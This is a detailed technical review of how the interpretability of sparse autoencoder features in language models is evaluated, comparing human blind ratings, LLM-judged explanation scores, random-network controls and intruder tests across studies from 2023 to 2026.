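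The low score would make sense if the explanation really produced one false alarm in every 90 tokens of ordinary text. That would mean about 11 false alarms for each time the feature fired, so the explanation would predict the feature poorly in practice. But 90 tokens are far too few to estimate such a rate, and one unlucky prediction can ruin the score of a good explanation. Bricken and colleagues also point out that the weighting favours explanations that focus on what a feature does not fire on.

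With importance scoring, many features fell to scores very close to zero, while neurons were relatively less affected. The team's suggested reason is that neurons fire more often on random text, which tests their explanations on what they do respond to. On average, 88% of the features' activations in the random examples were zero, compared with 54% for neurons. (The 88% is hard to reconcile with the stated firing rates, since a feature that fires on one token in a thousand should be off for 99.9% of random tokens.)

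The size of the gap between features and neurons in the automated scores therefore depends heavily on how the examples are weighted. The unweighted test measures whether an explanation can separate strong, weak and absent activations when all three are common. The weighted test measures whether the explanation would work on ordinary text, which is harder for a rare feature than for a neuron that fires all the time. The human rating has no equivalent of the weighted test, because the annotator never had to find a feature's rare activations in a large body of text.

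### The same problem in larger networks

The 2023 control involved one small network with a single layer. Heap and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, extended the comparison to language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weights
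- a similar model that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- the model as it was at initialisation, before any training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

The last version is a check that the score can fail at all, and the researchers expected it to perform at chance.

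For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and used the open model Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score them. They mainly used fuzzing, a method Paulo and colleagues had introduced. The judge model is given passages with certain tokens marked and uses the explanation to classify whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

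In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while scores for the version with noisy embeddings stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues also list individual scores for 16 randomly sampled features from each version, two from each of eight layers. The averages of these scores indicate their rough size. The table also includes token entropy, which is close to zero when a feature fires on one token and rises as its activation spreads over many tokens.

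| Version of Pythia-6.9b | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Score, all 16 features | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Before training | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noisy embeddings | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

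Each figure for a range of layers comes from only eight features, so differences of 0.05 or even 0.1 in the scores mean little. The difference in entropy is much larger and matches the pattern in the full samples. Features in the trained model become less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the random models do not. One feature from layer 28 of a random model fires only on the ampersand and scores a perfect 1.00. A feature from layer 20 of the trained model, which responds to parts of people's surnames, scores only 0.90, though most people would probably consider it more interesting.

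Consistent token vectors seem to be enough for a high average score, with or without learning. The random models, which still give each token a consistent vector, score well without any trained weights. The noisy version scores at chance even though it has all the trained weights.

Heap and colleagues checked several other explanations. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results, as did changing the number of features and how many could be active at once. One SAE, trained on the 1-billion-parameter model, was deliberately made very small, with only twice as many features as the model's activation vectors had coordinates and only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its automated scores were similar.

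The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed in larger ones. The paper presents this as consistent with the 2023 study, in which it says automated scores effectively distinguished random from trained one-layer networks. That claim holds for the 2023 study's output-token test but not for its activation scores, where the randomised control had the higher median. The study's human ratings also distinguished the two.

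The printed examples are also a reason for caution about individual scores. One feature from the trained model has five examples that all concern Procter & Gamble. Llama explained it as short fragments of words, and it scored 0.71. A feature from a fully random model has five examples containing the letters "cou", in words such as "couple". Llama explained it as polite expressions of gratitude, and it scored 0.95. Llama may have used different examples, so this doesn't prove the scores are wrong. But a person looking at the printed examples would probably explain both features better and might well rank them differently.

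### What the random models do and do not refute

Heap and colleagues say that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. They recommend that researchers routinely include random networks for comparison and measure how abstract features are. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title attributes the problem to the metrics, which seems a fairer description of the evidence.

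Single-token features, which researchers have known about since 2023, may account for the whole problem, and the entropy results largely support this explanation. In the random models, features that respond to a wider variety of tokens tend to score worse. The trained model also has features that respond to many different tokens and still score well. An average over all features hides this difference, but reporting scores separately for low-entropy and high-entropy features could reveal it, much as Bricken and colleagues separated out the single-token features.

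This would not fix everything. Excluding all single-token features would be a mistake, because some may be useful to a trained network. Entropy also doesn't measure abstraction. The noisy model's features have high entropy because they fire on an incoherent assortment of tokens. A feature's score isn't much evidence of learning unless the feature fires on a wide range of tokens and its explanation predicts them. Even then, the network might not use the feature.

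Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a related challenge in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a trained network, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B, and restricted what the SAE could learn. GPT-4o mini explained each feature and then judged which of 100 passages would activate it, when half of them did. In their headline comparison, accuracy averaged 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and 0.87 for restricted ones.

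The restriction behind the close match still leaves a lot of room for learning. Each feature's direction in the decoder began at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It could therefore turn by up to about 37 degrees, enough for the learned part of the direction to have 0.6 of its total length. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

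More importantly, the automated score depends on when a feature fires. The encoder determines that, and in these SAEs it was free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze the encoder at random values, so the SAE could not learn which patterns to detect, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This drop shows that the score is at least somewhat sensitive to learning. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, which is consistent with these mixed results.

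Some newer metrics separate real SAEs from simple controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) studies SAEs for an image model and compares their features with concepts that people labelled in pictures. Its matching scores dropped sharply when the researchers substituted an untrained SAE or random activations, and a score called TAPAScore fell almost to zero. But these controls are easier to distinguish from a real SAE than an SAE trained on a random network is. The fuzzing score also fell to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the model noisy embeddings, but it did not distinguish their trained networks from their random ones.

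## The 2024 studies: what was blind and what was not

In May 2024 Anthropic again compared features with neurons, this time in Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger model that was already in public use. Templeton and colleagues report no blind rating like the one the company ran in 2023. Google DeepMind did run blind ratings in 2024, but its raters compared one SAE design with another and saw no neurons.

### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

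Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The residual stream is the vector that carries information through the model, and each layer adds its output to that vector. To a first approximation, the vector's individual coordinates have no special meaning, so the team took neurons from the MLP layers that feed into the stream.

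This makes the comparison less direct than in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on the same neurons they compared it with. The residual stream may hold clearer or more abstract concepts than an MLP layer, whatever method one uses to find them. An SAE trained on the MLP neurons would have separated the effect of the SAE from the effect of the location.

For the human part of the comparison, the researchers inspected a random sample of 50 neurons and 50 features. They found the neurons significantly less interpretable because they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They do not mention blinding, and they report no scores, rubric or number of raters. Their conclusion is probably right, given how wide the gap was in 2023, but readers can't tell from it how large the difference was or how many of the 50 neurons made sense.

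The numerical comparison came from a language model, Claude 3 Opus, which explained and scored 100 random features and 100 random neurons by the 2023 procedure. The features scored significantly higher on average, so they are probably easier to predict than neurons. In 2023, however, the randomised control had scored higher than the real features on the same kind of measure.

The team also checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered neurons from earlier layers. For a random subset of features from the smallest SAE, they correlated each feature's activations with those of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature (0.3 squared), so most of these features were not copies of neurons.

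This finding is not evidence about whether people can understand the features. A random direction could easily have a low correlation with every neuron and be impossible to interpret, and a feature that exactly copied a neuron for DNA sequences would have a correlation of 1 and be perfectly clear. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons could still be interpretable despite the low correlations, and give this as their reason for inspecting the 50 neurons.

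### The specificity score

Claude 3 Opus also produced a specificity score, which is a rating of how well an explanation fits the text on which a unit fires. Templeton and colleagues gave it four levels:

- 0: the explanation has nothing to do with the passage, compared with ordinary internet text
- 1: it has a vague connection to the passage, or fits a part of it that is far from the highlighted words
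- 2: it has a loose connection to the highlighted words, or fits the text close to them
- 3: it clearly identifies the highlighted words

"Scaling Monosemanticity" first tested four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude rated how well about 1,000 activations of each feature matched its explanation. It judged the strong activations highly consistent with the explanations, and the weak ones less so. The researchers had picked these four because they were straightforward to interpret, and did not present them as typical. In a separate test on randomly chosen units, features were significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer.

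The rubric is much narrower than the 14-point human rubric of 2023. Claude marks single passages against an explanation, so the score doesn't cover the output tokens or the rater's confidence. The comparison with ordinary internet text is a sensible precaution, because otherwise an explanation such as "English prose" would fit almost every passage.

The middle levels are harder to apply. When the transit infrastructure feature is weakly active, its examples include mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. One person might consider a hole for a bolt loosely related to a tunnel and give it 2, while another might give it 0. It would help to know how often two people using this rubric agree, and how often Claude agrees with them. Templeton and colleagues say only, in a footnote, that they manually checked a number of examples to make sure Claude generally handled them correctly.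 They don't give the number of examples or the rate of agreement, or say whether the checkers gave their own ratings before seeing Claude's. The order matters because it is easier to accept a plausible rating than to arrive at the same one independently.

Researchers also disagree about how much weak activations matter. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples, on the grounds that the Golden Gate Bridge feature usually fires on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had noticed that the feature also fires, more weakly, on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. They were not very worried, because the largest activations have the most influence on the model, and because setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without greatly increasing the reconstruction error. This is a good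 argument for removing weak activations, but a less convincing one for ignoring them in an SAE that still has them.

### Anthropic's evaluations of June and August 2024

In June 2024, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared TopK SAEs with Gated SAEs, which determine whether a feature is on separately from how strongly it is on. The comparison appeared in *Circuits Updates June 2024*, one of the short, informal reports that Anthropic's interpretability team publishes between papers. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. *Enterprise AI Analysis of Circuits Updates June 2024*, a consultancy's summary, describes blinded human evaluations alongside an automated score. A vendor's summary is weak evidence of how a study was done, so the blinding is likely but unconfirmed.

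The results are easier to establish than the method. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, cites Cunningham and Conerly as finding the two designs similarly interpretable. It also cites a finding that TopK SAEs have more features that fire very often, and that these features tend to be harder to interpret when many features are active at once.

The August 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduced two automated tests that leave out the written explanation of the feature. In both, Claude gets examples of text that activates the feature, much as a human rater would, and uses them to make a prediction.

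The contrastive test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one concept. Claude writes a sentence that involves, say, photosynthesis or sarcasm, and a second that is as similar as possible without that concept. The researchers look for features that fire on only one of the two. Claude then examines a feature's usual examples and predicts which sentence activated it. The team used this test because features often fail to behave as their interpretation suggests. For example, a "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

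In the sort test, a rater sees two features and one new passage, and picks the feature that the passage is more likely to activate. Guessing would be right half the time on either test. The sort test should detect polysemantic features, because their strongest examples would be a poor guide to their other activations. The team also hoped to learn whether closely related features can be told apart.

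The researchers had developed many possible metrics and needed to decide which to trust. They trained standard SAEs with different numbers of features and for different lengths of time, then plotted each metric against the SAE's loss (reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty) on evaluation data. Based on earlier experiments, they strongly believed that a lower loss means better features, so they chose metrics by whether they reliably improved as the loss fell, not by whether they agreed with human ratings. They selected three metrics, a version of the sort test and two versions of the contrastive test.

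Comparing a metric with the loss is an easy way to check for noise, since a metric that varies at random as SAEs get larger and train for longer is probably too noisy to be useful. But this method assumes that a lower loss makes features easier to understand, and whether it does is one of the main questions about SAEs. Templeton and colleagues found the loss a useful but imperfect proxy, and had little confidence that it was the best one. Karvonen and colleagues later warned that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction may not correspond to interpretability.

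Suppose a larger SAE lowers its loss by splitting one clear feature for coffee into five that nobody can tell apart. People might then find the larger SAE harder to understand. A metric that matched their judgement would get worse as the loss fell, and the researchers would reject it. The version of the sort test they kept would probably miss the problem because it used random pairs of features, and in an SAE with about 260,000 features, such a pair will very rarely both be about coffee.

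Anthropic's researchers then used the three metrics, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, to compare six types of SAE. The newer designs scored better than the standard one and about the same as each other. The researchers took the improvement over the standard design as validating their method. That seems too generous, since the newer designs already balanced reconstruction and sparsity better, and the researchers had chosen metrics that track those two quantities. They were more cautious about the similar scores among the newer designs, and said their tests probably couldn't detect the small differences between them.

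### Google DeepMind's blind rating of Gated SAEs

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced the Gated design to stop the usual sparsity penalty from shrinking activations. They ran a blind comparison with standard SAEs to check that the better reconstructions had not made the features less interpretable.

The raters saw randomly sampled features from two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The SAEs came from the MLP layer outputs, attention layer outputs and residual stream of each model. For each feature, a rater decided whether there was an explanation for its behaviour, especially on its strongest examples, and wrote the explanation down. The rater also answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was interpretable.

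| | Pythia-2.8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of site and layer | 15 | 12 |
| SAE designs | 2 | 2 |
| Ratings of each design per combination | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 150 | 192 |

Pythia had five raters. Gemma had seven, one of whom did a double share, which accounts for the eight ratings.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the 150 and the 192 as features, and both numbers equal the number of ratings, so each feature must have had exactly one rating. Although the study had several raters, it therefore cannot show how often two people agree about the same feature.

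The raters were not supposed to know the design, site or layer of any feature. The one lapse involved 64 of the 342 features, those from the Gemma attention SAEs. Because of a debugging problem, the raters scored these separately and knew which site they came from. This probably did little harm, because the raters still didn't know which features came from Gated SAEs.

For the analysis, the researchers counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. They matched each Gated feature with a standard feature from the same model, site and layer that the same person had rated, and subtracted one label from the other. If a rater's leniency adds an amount $s$ to every label, it disappears from the difference:

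$$(q_{\text{gated}} + s) - (q_{\text{standard}} + s) = q_{\text{gated}} - q_{\text{standard}}$$

Here $q$ is the label that a rater of average severity would have given. Take two imaginary raters, one strict and one lenient:

| | Gated feature | Standard feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | Maybe (1) | No (0) | 1 |
| Lenient rater | Yes (2) | Maybe (1) | 1 |

The strict rater gave the Gated feature the same label that the lenient rater gave the standard one, so the pooled labels for the two designs overlap. The difference between each rater's own two labels shows that both rated the Gated feature one step higher.

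Every rater judged equal numbers of both designs, so leniency would not have favoured either design even without the pairing. Pairing removes the noise caused by differences in leniency. It works less well at the ends of the scale, since a rater who answers "Yes" to nearly everything will produce a difference of zero for most pairs. It also does not remove the largest source of noise, which is that one feature in a pair may happen to be much clearer than the other.

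The researchers tested the differences with Pratt's variant of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. Pratt's variant includes zeros in the ranking but leaves them out of the totals. For example, if the differences are 0, 0, 1, 1, −1 and 2, the zeros share ranks 1 and 2, the three differences of size 1 each get the average rank of 4, and the 2 gets rank 6. The positive total is 14 and the negative total is 4. If neither design were better, the two totals would tend to be similar.

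| | Mean difference | 90% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Pythia-2.8B | not given | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | not given | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

A mean difference of 0.13 is equivalent to moving about one Gated feature in eight up by one label. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated features are at least comparable to standard ones, but say they can't definitively call Gated features more interpretable. This seems right, because the interval makes it unlikely that Gated features are much worse, but the test was one-sided. The interval also covers only 90%, and a conventional 95% interval would extend slightly below zero.

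The study was also too small to settle the question. The width of the interval implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 1. If the true mean difference were 0.13, a study with 171 pairs would have only about a 50% chance of reaching p < 0.05, and it would need about 390 pairs for an 80% chance.

The overall difference comes almost entirely from the MLP outputs. Each of the three sites contributed 57 pairs, and the advantage at the MLP outputs was three times the overall average. That result would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing three sites, and the sites also differed from one another in a separate test (p = 0.047). But the researchers also looked for differences between layers and between raters, and with that many comparisons one would want to see the result replicated before relying on it.

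The labels differed between raters in the Gemma data (p = 0.03) and when the two models were combined (p = 0.01), but not clearly in the Pythia data (p = 0.13). The combined result is partly confounded because some raters saw a larger share of Gemma features than others. The researchers consider this weak evidence that raters differ, and a sign that the labels are still quite subjective. Since every rater saw different features, these tests can detect only differences in how generously raters scored on average, not disagreement about particular features.

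### JumpReLU SAEs: people and Gemini on the same designs

Three months later, an overlapping team at Google DeepMind published *Jumping Ahead*, which introduced JumpReLU SAEs. They compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs in Gemma 2 9B, using blind human ratings and automated scores.

The human study covered 81 SAEs, spanning three designs, three sites, three layers and three levels of sparsity. Five people each rated one feature from every SAE, in random order, which gave 405 ratings. The question differed slightly from the one in the Gated study. Raters saw examples from the full range of activation strengths and decided whether the feature was mostly monosemantic. This standard is harder to meet, because a feature can have a clear explanation for its strongest examples and still respond to something unrelated at lower activations.

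The automated scores were simulation scores for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, with Gemini Flash as both explainer and simulator.

| | Human ratings | Automated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Five people | Gemini Flash |
| SAEs | 81 | 154 |
| Sample | 405 ratings | About 154,000 features |
| Judgement | Mostly monosemantic: Yes, Maybe or No | Correlation of predicted and true activations |
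| Difference between designs | Similar for all three | Small; the mean for JumpReLU was slightly above that for Gated |
| Untrained SAE | Not included | Much lower, but clearly above zero |

The human ratings and the automated scores both show that the designs are close. Only the automated scores show a small difference between them, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because the human study could not have detected a difference that small. Each design had 135 human ratings. If half of them were "Yes", the 95% interval would extend about 8 percentage points in each direction, and two designs would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The automated sample was hundreds of times larger, but even there the difference between the designs was small compared with the variation among features of the same design.

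A larger problem with the human result is that the raters saw nothing that should have scored badly. In 2023 the neurons scored badly, which showed that the rater could tell clear units from unclear ones. Without neurons or features from an untrained SAE, similar ratings for three designs could mean that the designs are equally good or that the raters could not detect the differences. Gemini gave markedly lower scores to features from an untrained SAE. Mixing a few dozen of these features in with the others would have tested the human raters in the same way.

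The automated scores have a different weakness, which is that Gemini predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, although it did not see the true activations again. If a feature responds to sport in general but all the passages are about football, an explanation that mentions only football would score very well on these passages but badly on new ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had used different examples for explanation and prediction for this reason. Reusing the passages probably raised the scores for all the designs, so it matters more for the absolute scores than for the comparison between designs.

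Neither method provides much evidence about the features that fire most often. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and Cunningham and Conerly had found such features harder to interpret in some SAEs. They make up less than 0.06% of the features in any of the SAEs, so a random sample of 405 would probably contain none. Yet 0.06% of an SAE with 131,000 features is about 79 features, and if each fired on a tenth of tokens, about eight would be active on a typical token. As in the 2023 sample, counting every feature equally can hide a small group that is involved in almost everything the model does.

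The paper reports the human and automated results separately, each grouped by SAE design. It does not compare the two on individual features, although the raters and Gemini worked on many of the same SAEs.

### Labels that fit only some of the activations

Anthropic's claims about Claude 3 Sonnet are hard for outsiders to check because the model is proprietary. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce them on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the feature explanations.

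Ronge and colleagues tested the specificity rubric on one feature, which o4-mini had explained as mentions of coffee and related terms. Templeton and colleagues had asked Claude to rate text that activated a feature. Ronge and colleagues instead chose several sentences for each of the rubric's four levels and measured how strongly the feature fired. Both the average and the maximum activation rose from each level to the next. This supports the explanation, but the test is small, and they chose the sentences themselves to suit the feature's description.

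Other explanations proved inaccurate. A feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", also fires on "coffin" and seems to respond to the letters "coff". One labelled as about Morocco fires on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires just as readily on a camera's exposure settings.

These examples show how a human rating and an automated score could conflict. A person who saw both "coffee" and "coffin" in the display could explain the feature as the letters "coff" and reasonably call it monosemantic. A specificity score for the label "references to coffee" would penalise the same feature each time it activated on "coffin". But if the word "coffin" never appeared in the test passages, the incorrect label would score as well as the correct one. Ordinary text mentions coffee far more often than coffins, so a random sample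 of activations may well not reveal the error. Sentences written to distinguish the two explanations would be more likely to reveal it.

Ronge and colleagues also found five features with labels about coffee in a single layer. They chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for cafés and coffee culture, and checked whether each set activated its own feature most strongly. Only two of the five sets did, and the researchers conclude that the labels don't distinguish the features. The test was rather hard on the labels because it used words and short phrases without context. For example, the feature labelled as drinks, particularly wine and coffee, fires mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank". It doesn't fire on "coffee" alone, but it does on "cup of poison".

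Even so, the overlap is a problem, and people who rate features one at a time will not see it. They might give each of the five a high mark, but someone looking for the café culture feature could not rely on the labels to choose it.

Some labels fit hardly any of a feature's activations. One feature labelled as discussions of climate change and its impacts fires on nearly 97% of tokens. Such a label might still look convincing to raters who see only strong activations, which is another reason to show them examples from every activation interval and, preferably, the feature's overall firing rate.

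These results don't show how common bad features are, because Ronge and colleagues chose their examples. They acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative study, but argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern if people want to use features in safety-critical settings. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether features are easier to understand than neurons. They used no human raters and tested no neurons, and many neurons might have failed the same tests more badly.

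## Tests with a right answer in place of ratings

A rating of "interpretable" can't be checked, because if one person finds a feature clear and another finds it muddled, there is no fact about which of them is right. Some researchers have therefore given people a task with a right answer instead. In an intruder test, a person sees several examples that activate a unit and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing succeeds at a known rate, so scores can be compared with chance. Blinding also matters less than it does for ratings, because knowing that a unit is a feature rather than a neuron, or hoping that it will look good, does not help anyone find the intruder.

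### From word lists to images

The idea comes from research on topic models, which sort documents into topics, each a list of words with probabilities. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes two ways for people to judge a topic: rating it directly, usually on a three-point scale, and word intrusion, in which they pick out the word that doesn't belong. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised word intrusion in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They took the five most probable words in a topic and added a sixth that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. Most people readily pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow.

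Eight people answered each item, and the topic's score was the share who found the intruder. Wrong answers could also show that one of the model's own words seemed out of place. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight chose "taxis", which the model had put there. Chang and colleagues also found that models better at predicting unseen text often had topics that made less sense to people. This is a reason to doubt Anthropic's 2024 method of choosing interpretability metrics by how well they track an SAE's loss.

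For image models, researchers made the test a forced choice between two pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports that after seeing synthetic images that strongly activated the unit, people chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did even better after seeing natural photographs.

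*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine models with more than 1,900 participants. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. With natural photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time.

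However, the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply. The units that people found easiest at the extremes did not reliably stay easy with the less extreme images. Tests with a right answer therefore still need to include weaker activations, as raters of language-model units had already learned to do.

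### The intruder test for SAE features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to text. They trained four SAEs on MLP outputs from different layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Each item has five 32-token passages. Four activate the feature being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one. The four activating passages come from the same decile of the feature's activation strength. Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

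The activating tokens are highlighted, so an intruder with no highlights would be easy to identify. The researchers therefore highlight random tokens in the intruder, about as many as in the other passages.

Here are two shortened items for the invented feature that fires on recipe measurements, with the highlighted words in bold. Passage 3 is the intruder in both.

| | Item from a strong decile | Item from a weak decile |
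|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whisk in two **tablespoons** of olive oil | They scored early in the World **Cup** final |
| 2 | Add three **cups** of stock and simmer | We waited **half** an hour for the bus |
| 3 | The council approved the **new** budget | The **captain** missed a late penalty |
| 4 | Stir a **teaspoon** of cinnamon into the milk | Pour the batter into a greased **tin** |
| 5 | Top with half a **cup** of sugar | She drank a **cup** of tea by the window |

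The strong item is easy. In the weak one, somebody who groups the two football passages together may well choose passage 2 or 4.

A feature's score is the proportion of items the judge gets right, averaged over the deciles. Most features in the human study had only 10 to 20 items, so individual scores are imprecise. If a person solves 12 of 15, the score is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 93%.

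Paulo and Belrose were the human judges. They did not know which decile an item came from, and they shuffled the features so that the same one rarely appeared several times in a row. Judging their own SAEs is less of a problem here than it would be for ratings, though people with less practice at reading feature activations might score lower.

Human accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Some of these correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If a judge either recognises the pattern or guesses at random, the share of items on which the judge recognises it is

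$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the accuracy of guessing. (Cohen's kappa has the same form.) An accuracy of 65% implies that the judges recognised the pattern in about 56% of items, and 78% implies about 73%. Real judges also have partial hunches, so these are only rough figures, but they make tests with different guessing rates easier to compare.

Knowing the guessing rate also allows a threshold with a statistical meaning, unlike the subjective one in the 2023 rating. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the test to 141 features of a protein model and counts a feature as interpretable if accuracy is 50% or more. With at least 24 items per feature, a judge who guessed would reach 50% no more than about once in a thousand attempts. If the paper had only required accuracy significantly above chance, 61 of the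 141 features would have counted as interpretable.

### Models as intruder judges

Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to five language models. The Spearman correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores and the human ones was 0.85 across the 56 features. The table gives Pearson correlations:

| Judge | Correlation with the human | Correlation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | – |
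| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |

This is much better evidence than the group averages of 2023 and 2024, because it compares people and models on the same features, without neurons mixed in to inflate the correlation. But the sample is small. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.74 to 0.90 around 0.84 and 0.64 to 0.86 around 0.77, so we can't be confident about the order of the four stronger models.

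The smallest Llama model solved only 27% of the items, barely more than guessing would achieve, but still reached a correlation of 0.64, because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Someone who used this model to select features with a fixed threshold would reject nearly all of them, including many that people find clear.

The four stronger models agreed with one another (correlations of 0.85 to 0.91) more closely than any of them agreed with the human. This may be because the models share habits that people do not have. But the human answered only 10 to 20 items per feature, while each model answered 100. The human scores are therefore noisier, which alone would lower their correlations with the models' scores.

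Most features got higher scores when the human took the test than when the models did. Paulo and Belrose take this as good news because it suggests that the models are not finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. That seems right for these models, but the human had an advantage. A model started every item afresh, whereas a person who had done ten items on one feature had seen 40 passages that activate it, so some of the gap may come from memory. A stronger model could also notice patterns that people miss, which would make its scores too generous.

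A smaller check involved two people and 40 features. Their scores correlated at 0.87, which limits how closely any automated score could be expected to match either person's. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so Claude looks nearly as good as a second person by the first comparison and clearly worse by the second. Each feature had only three to five items, so a single answer moves a score by at least 20 points, and none of the three correlations is precise.

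Paulo and Belrose also compared the human intruder scores with other automated scores for the 56 features:

| Automated score | Needs a written explanation | Correlation with human intruder score |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder test | No | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing (are the marked tokens the right ones?) | Yes | 0.69 |
| Detection (does the passage activate the feature?) | Yes | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | No | 0.48 |

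Fuzzing and detection may do worse because a poor explanation can lower the score of a clear feature. This comparison also puts them at a disadvantage, since the human and the intruder-judging model did the same task. If people had judged whether explanations fit, fuzzing might have matched their judgments more closely.

Example embedding uses a small network, with 22 million parameters, instead of a large model. The network turns each passage into a vector, and the score measures how reliably a new passage, activating or non-activating, lies closer to others of its own kind than to the other kind. The method is fast, but the network mostly captures what a passage is about and is unlikely to understand the highlighting. A feature for the word "cup" fires in passages on many subjects, so it could get a low score even though a person would understand it immediately.

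### What changes with activation strength

Features were harder to recognise at low activations, as in earlier studies. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the bottom one. The clearest features were an exception, with accuracy above 75% even in the low deciles.

Taking all four activating passages from one decile can hide the fact that a feature responds to unrelated things. Suppose a feature fires strongly on "coffee" and weakly on "coffin". An item from a high decile would contain four passages with "coffee", an item from a low decile would contain four with "coffin", and the intruder would be obvious in both. The feature could therefore get an excellent score.

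A variant of the test partly addresses this. All five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different activation decile. If a feature were monosemantic and simply on or off, the deciles would look alike and a judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a passage from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time. It found a passage from the highest decile among four from the lowest only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance. This may be because the strong passage looked like the best example of the pattern, so Llama chose a vaguer one instead.

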